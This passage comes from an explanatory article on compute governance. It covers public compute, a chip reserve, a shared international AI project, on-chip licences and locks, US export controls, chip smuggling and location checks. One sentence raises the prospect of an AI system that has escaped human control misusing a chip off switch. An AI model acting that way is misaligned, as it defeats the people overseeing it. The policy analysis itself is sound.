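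More advanced methods would let developers prove how they had used their compute. Chips could keep a secure log of their work, which the developer would later show to inspectors. A technique called proof-of-learning has the developer produce evidence of how much compute a training run used. A regulator could match this evidence to a particular data centre and see how much of the centre's capacity was left for other work. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works.

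Reliable checks could also calm rival governments. During the Cold War, American politicians overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and pressed for more of their own. A country that sees a rival building huge data centres might make the same mistake about AI. But the technology for these checks is at an early stage, and a badly designed system could reveal the information it was meant to protect.

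### Compute for research and defence

Governments can also use compute to encourage work that companies neglect. They could give it to researchers in public health, clean energy or education, who often can't outbid AI companies for chips. Sastry and colleagues are especially interested in defensive technology, which society will need once dangerous AI abilities spread too widely for compute governance to contain. For example, a government could pay for hospitals to run AI systems that detect cyberattacks.

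Several governments already provide public compute. The report mentions the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the EU's EuroHPC. Isambard-AI, an AIRR computer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. EuroHPC's JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000, but that is still less than 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A run of 10^26 operations would take JUPITER more than five months and Isambard-AI about two years, even if they did nothing else. These machines are more useful for smaller models and for studying existing ones than for competing at the frontier.

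The United States has newer plans. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that SB 53 establishes CalCompute, a public cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says, more cautiously, that the law calls for the cluster's development. A November 2025 presidential order, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to combine the resources it uses for the mission into one secure platform.

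Free compute is of little use to a group without skilled staff, and many economists would rather give people money to spend as they choose. Recipients also need supervision, since universities, like companies, can do dangerous research.

### Sharing compute more widely

Compute is unevenly distributed within countries and between them. Academics have far less of it than companies, which is one reason many professors have moved to industry. That leaves fewer people to train students or check companies' claims. A government can help by buying academics time on commercial clouds or by building its own computers. Buying time is quicker, but it strengthens the largest cloud companies. It can also leave countries other than the United States and China dependent on foreign firms, which might raise prices or cut off access for political reasons.

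Export controls redistribute compute by denying it to some countries. Sastry and colleagues also discuss the opposite policy of helping poorer countries get more. Sending them chips would often achieve little, because data centres need reliable electricity, water and skilled workers. Several countries could build a shared data centre, but this would take years. A faster option is to reserve part of an existing data centre for them at a reduced price.

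This policy can conflict with safety. Governments may prefer to keep AI chips in countries that can prevent theft and misuse. Poorer countries often have weaker regulators, so strictly applying that preference would shut out many of the countries the policy was supposed to help.

### A reserve of chips

Governments could also use compute to change the overall speed of AI progress. A simple quota would limit the number of AI chips made each year. It would raise prices and discourage companies from building factories, which would be a problem if governments later wanted more chips.

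Under a "compute reserve", a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices and decide when to sell or rent them out, without limiting production. Sastry and colleagues imagine officials reviewing the evidence every six months. If AI were advancing slightly too fast for society to adapt, buyers might receive only half of the chips they ordered in the previous six months. The reserve would buy the other half and keep it for at least six months. A company that ordered 10,000 chips would get 5,000, but the manufacturer would still be paid for all 10,000.

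This would slow progress less than it might seem. Suppose companies order the same number of chips every six months, and the reserve holds half of each order for six months. In the first period, buyers get half the usual number. After that, they get the usual number each period, half from new orders and half from the reserve. The average chip arrives three months late, and the delay never grows. To slow progress further, the reserve would have to hold back a larger share or keep the chips for longer.

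Waiting costs money, because newer chips make old ones less valuable. If resale prices fall as fast as performance per dollar has been rising, a chip loses about 18% of its value in six months. The reserve could recover some of that loss by renting out its chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects. But its purchases might push up the price of compute for everyone else.

The political danger is greater, because officials who controlled the reserve could favour certain companies or refuse to supply their opponents, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby them. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve with central banks, which control the money supply and are often independent of politicians. But they note that society rarely lets policymakers set the pace of an entire technical field, and they leave open whether it should.

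A reserve also doesn't slow the discovery of better algorithms. Kaplan describes a newer proposal to measure models instead of rationing chips. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would stay within a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a reserve, this would account for algorithms that reduce loss without using more chips. But each company would enforce the limit on itself, while its competitors had an incentive to exceed it.

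### A CERN for AI

The most ambitious allocation proposal is for countries to build a large AI data centre together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment few could afford alone. The project could train frontier models, work on public goods such as medicine, or concentrate on making AI safe. It could let people in member countries use its models over the internet while keeping the weights private, then publish the weights once better models had made them less risky.

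Sastry and colleagues see several advantages in a shared international AI project. An international body would have a stronger claim than a private company to make decisions that affect everyone, and it could pause if a member raised a safety concern. The project might also build trust between rivals. Each country could increase its contribution as the others did, and the more it contributed, the less able it would be to run a secret project of the same size. Rivals have cooperated on expensive science before, such as the International Space Station.

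But a successful AI project might give its members a large economic or military advantage over everyone else, which the space station didn't. Its members would have to agree on who controlled the models and who could use them, and the report finds no convincing plan for this. Several independent projects might also find better safety methods than a single one. In the worst case, an oppressive government could gain control of the project, with no comparable system elsewhere to compete with it.

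## Can rules be enforced through chips, and what gets around them?

Deciding who gets chips is a crude way to control AI, because the same owner can use them for harmless work one month and dangerous work the next. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss a third use of compute, enforcement, which means making people follow the rules once they have the chips. A regulator can fine or prosecute offenders, or stop them from buying more chips. Sastry and colleagues also sketch four ways to build rules into chips or cloud services, but they call this approach "highly speculative" because nobody has shown that it is feasible or would withstand attacks.

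### Four ways to build in a rule

Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips. A manufacturer could design chips that communicate at full speed within a small approved group but very slowly with anything outside it. Their owner could still do ordinary AI work, but couldn't efficiently combine tens of thousands of them for one training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that exporting such chips would be a more targeted policy than the US restrictions on sales to China, although no such chips existed when they wrote in 2024. The main drawback is that the limit might also slow harmless work. Researchers still have to find the right speed, and training methods that need less communication, such as DiLoCo, could make the limit less effective.

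Regulators could also require chips to have a digital licence that expires. A small security processor on the chip would hold the licence, and the chip would slow down or stop working unless the regulator renewed it. Export controls now depend on who buys a chip, because governments can't reliably see what happens to it afterwards. With renewable licences, a government could restrict particular uses instead. But hackers, or an AI system that had escaped human control, might use this off switch to shut down computers people depend on, and officials might abuse it. Sastry and colleagues think such a switch may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

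For the riskiest training runs, chips could be made to start only after several parties, perhaps including a government regulator and an independent auditor, had approved the job with cryptographic signatures. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, called permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person to open. Shared control would stop one reckless company from acting alone, but it would also let any signatory block useful research. The signatories would need details of the run, which could expose trade secrets. They would also have to vote on a model that nobody had built or tested yet, a problem that doesn't arise with nuclear weapons.

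The proposal for cloud companies needs no new chips. Cloud companies could require customers who want large amounts of compute to meet certain conditions, such as submitting audit results before a large release, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Because cloud companies profit from accepting customers, Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators set the conditions. This proposal is the most practical of the four, since cloud companies already control who uses their machines, but it doesn't cover developers who own their data centres.

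### Export controls since 2022

US export controls are the main real-world test of using chips to restrict AI. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly.

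A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection speed test, which brought these chips under the controls too. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches in other countries. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

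US policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials used to refuse such sales by default, but now they review applications case by case. A US laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen remote users, and total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

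That cap still allows a lot of compute. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek permission to send 50,000 to China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so at the speed the 2024 report assumes, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 78 days.

The controls also barely covered renting. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US controls therefore didn't stop a data centre in another country from renting chips to a Chinese company that couldn't buy them.

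The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempts most sales to American companies in those countries.

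A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that gives

990 × 16 = 15,840

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. At the report's assumed speed, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The rule covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer. It resembles the report's proposal for cloud companies, except that access depends on where a customer is based rather than how safely it behaves.

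### Smuggled chips and how to find them

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that people were already trying to get around the controls by smuggling chips. The evidence is now very strong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first acknowledgement that such chips had reached China illegally.

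Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. When senators asked about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, Huang said he had not believed it was diverting chips and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

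Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had every reason to play it down, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable" but says that its volume is unknown. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether smuggling supplies a small or large share of China's compute.

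Checking where chips are could help find smuggled ones. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would rule out China. A slow reply proves much less, since an ordinary network delay could cause it.

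CSET concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more costly. It recommends physical inspections to follow up those leads and an independent organisation to run the system. It also finds serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Even a perfect location check would only report a missing chip, whereas an expiring licence could stop the chip from working.

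Nvidia has already deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says helps to detect and prevent smuggling. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone had diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods such as signals and inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections and says inspectors should arrive with little or no warning.

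The industry disagrees about whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, but CSET's findings and Nvidia's own system make his account plausible.

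The act is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. On the day of the hearing, Scott backed adding a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act became law in December 2026, its main requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

### Weaker chips, Chinese chips and copied answers

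The report also predicted that developers without the best chips would learn to use larger numbers of weaker ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek partly confirmed this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. These chips calculate as fast as H100s, but their connections to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast. The slower connections were a mild version of the report's proposed limit on networking, but they did not stop DeepSeek from building a very capable model. A limit would have to be much stricter to have the intended effect.

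Sastry and colleagues expected export controls to encourage China, in the longer term, to build a supply chain without American involvement, often called decoupling, though they thought this would be extremely difficult. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each chip matched an H100, together they would have less than a seventh of the capacity of Colossus 2.

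But China doesn't need to match American production to train large models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as about 105,000 H100s. At the report's assumed speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 37 days. So China's chip shortage is more likely to limit how many large models its companies can train, and how many customers they can serve, than to prevent any single run.

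Chinese developers may also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This requires access to the stronger model's answers but not to the chips that produced them, so export controls on hardware don't prevent it. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Distillation still requires chips to train the new model, and it is better suited to catching up with leading models than to surpassing them.

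### Do the controls work or backfire?

The best argument that the controls work is that China has gained far less AI compute than the United States since 2022. Smuggling and remote access also suggest that Chinese companies can't easily replace American chips. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

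None of this shows how China would have done without controls. American companies also have more money to spend on data centres, so the gap in compute might have been large anyway. Distillation makes the gap between models even harder to interpret. If Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, their models could stay close behind even while the controls severely restrict their compute.

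The controls may also backfire. They reduce American chip companies' revenue and give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic suppliers. Sastry and colleagues add that controls on whole countries block harmless research, raise international tension and can make researchers feel targeted for where they come from. Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia profits from those sales, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If China stops relying on American chips, the United States can no longer use them to influence Chinese AI, including to make it safer.

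China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the export controls can't be the only cause of decoupling. They have probably sped it up while leaving Chinese companies with less compute in the meantime. This tradeoff may be good if the next few years matter most, but bad if governments later want to use chips to enforce an international agreement. Allowing H200 sales reverses the tradeoff, giving Chinese companies more compute now but less reason to buy from Huawei.

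The controls have done less to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that found ways to attack Firefox, comes from a Chinese company.

### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails to limit the harm that compute governance could do. The rule on remote access clearly meets the first and goes only part of the way on the others:

1. **Leave out small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI.** The rule covers only advanced chips, and only customers who use the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.
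2. **Protect privacy.** Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, which they can do without reading the customers' data. But to apply the exemption for recommendation systems, they also need to know something about what a customer is doing.
3. **Restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too serious to deal with afterwards.** The bureau cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which fit this description. However, the rule applies to almost any large Chinese customer, including one that wants to develop medicines.
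4. **Review the rules often.** The report recommends doing this at least once a year, because thresholds quickly go out of date. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, which gives the bureau one chance to correct the threshold but is no substitute for yearly reviews.
5. **Include legal safeguards against abuse.** The report's examples include public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and the right to challenge decisions in court. Officials will consider each licence application individually, and the bureau is consulting the public. But the rule took effect three days after the bureau released it, two months before the consultation ends.
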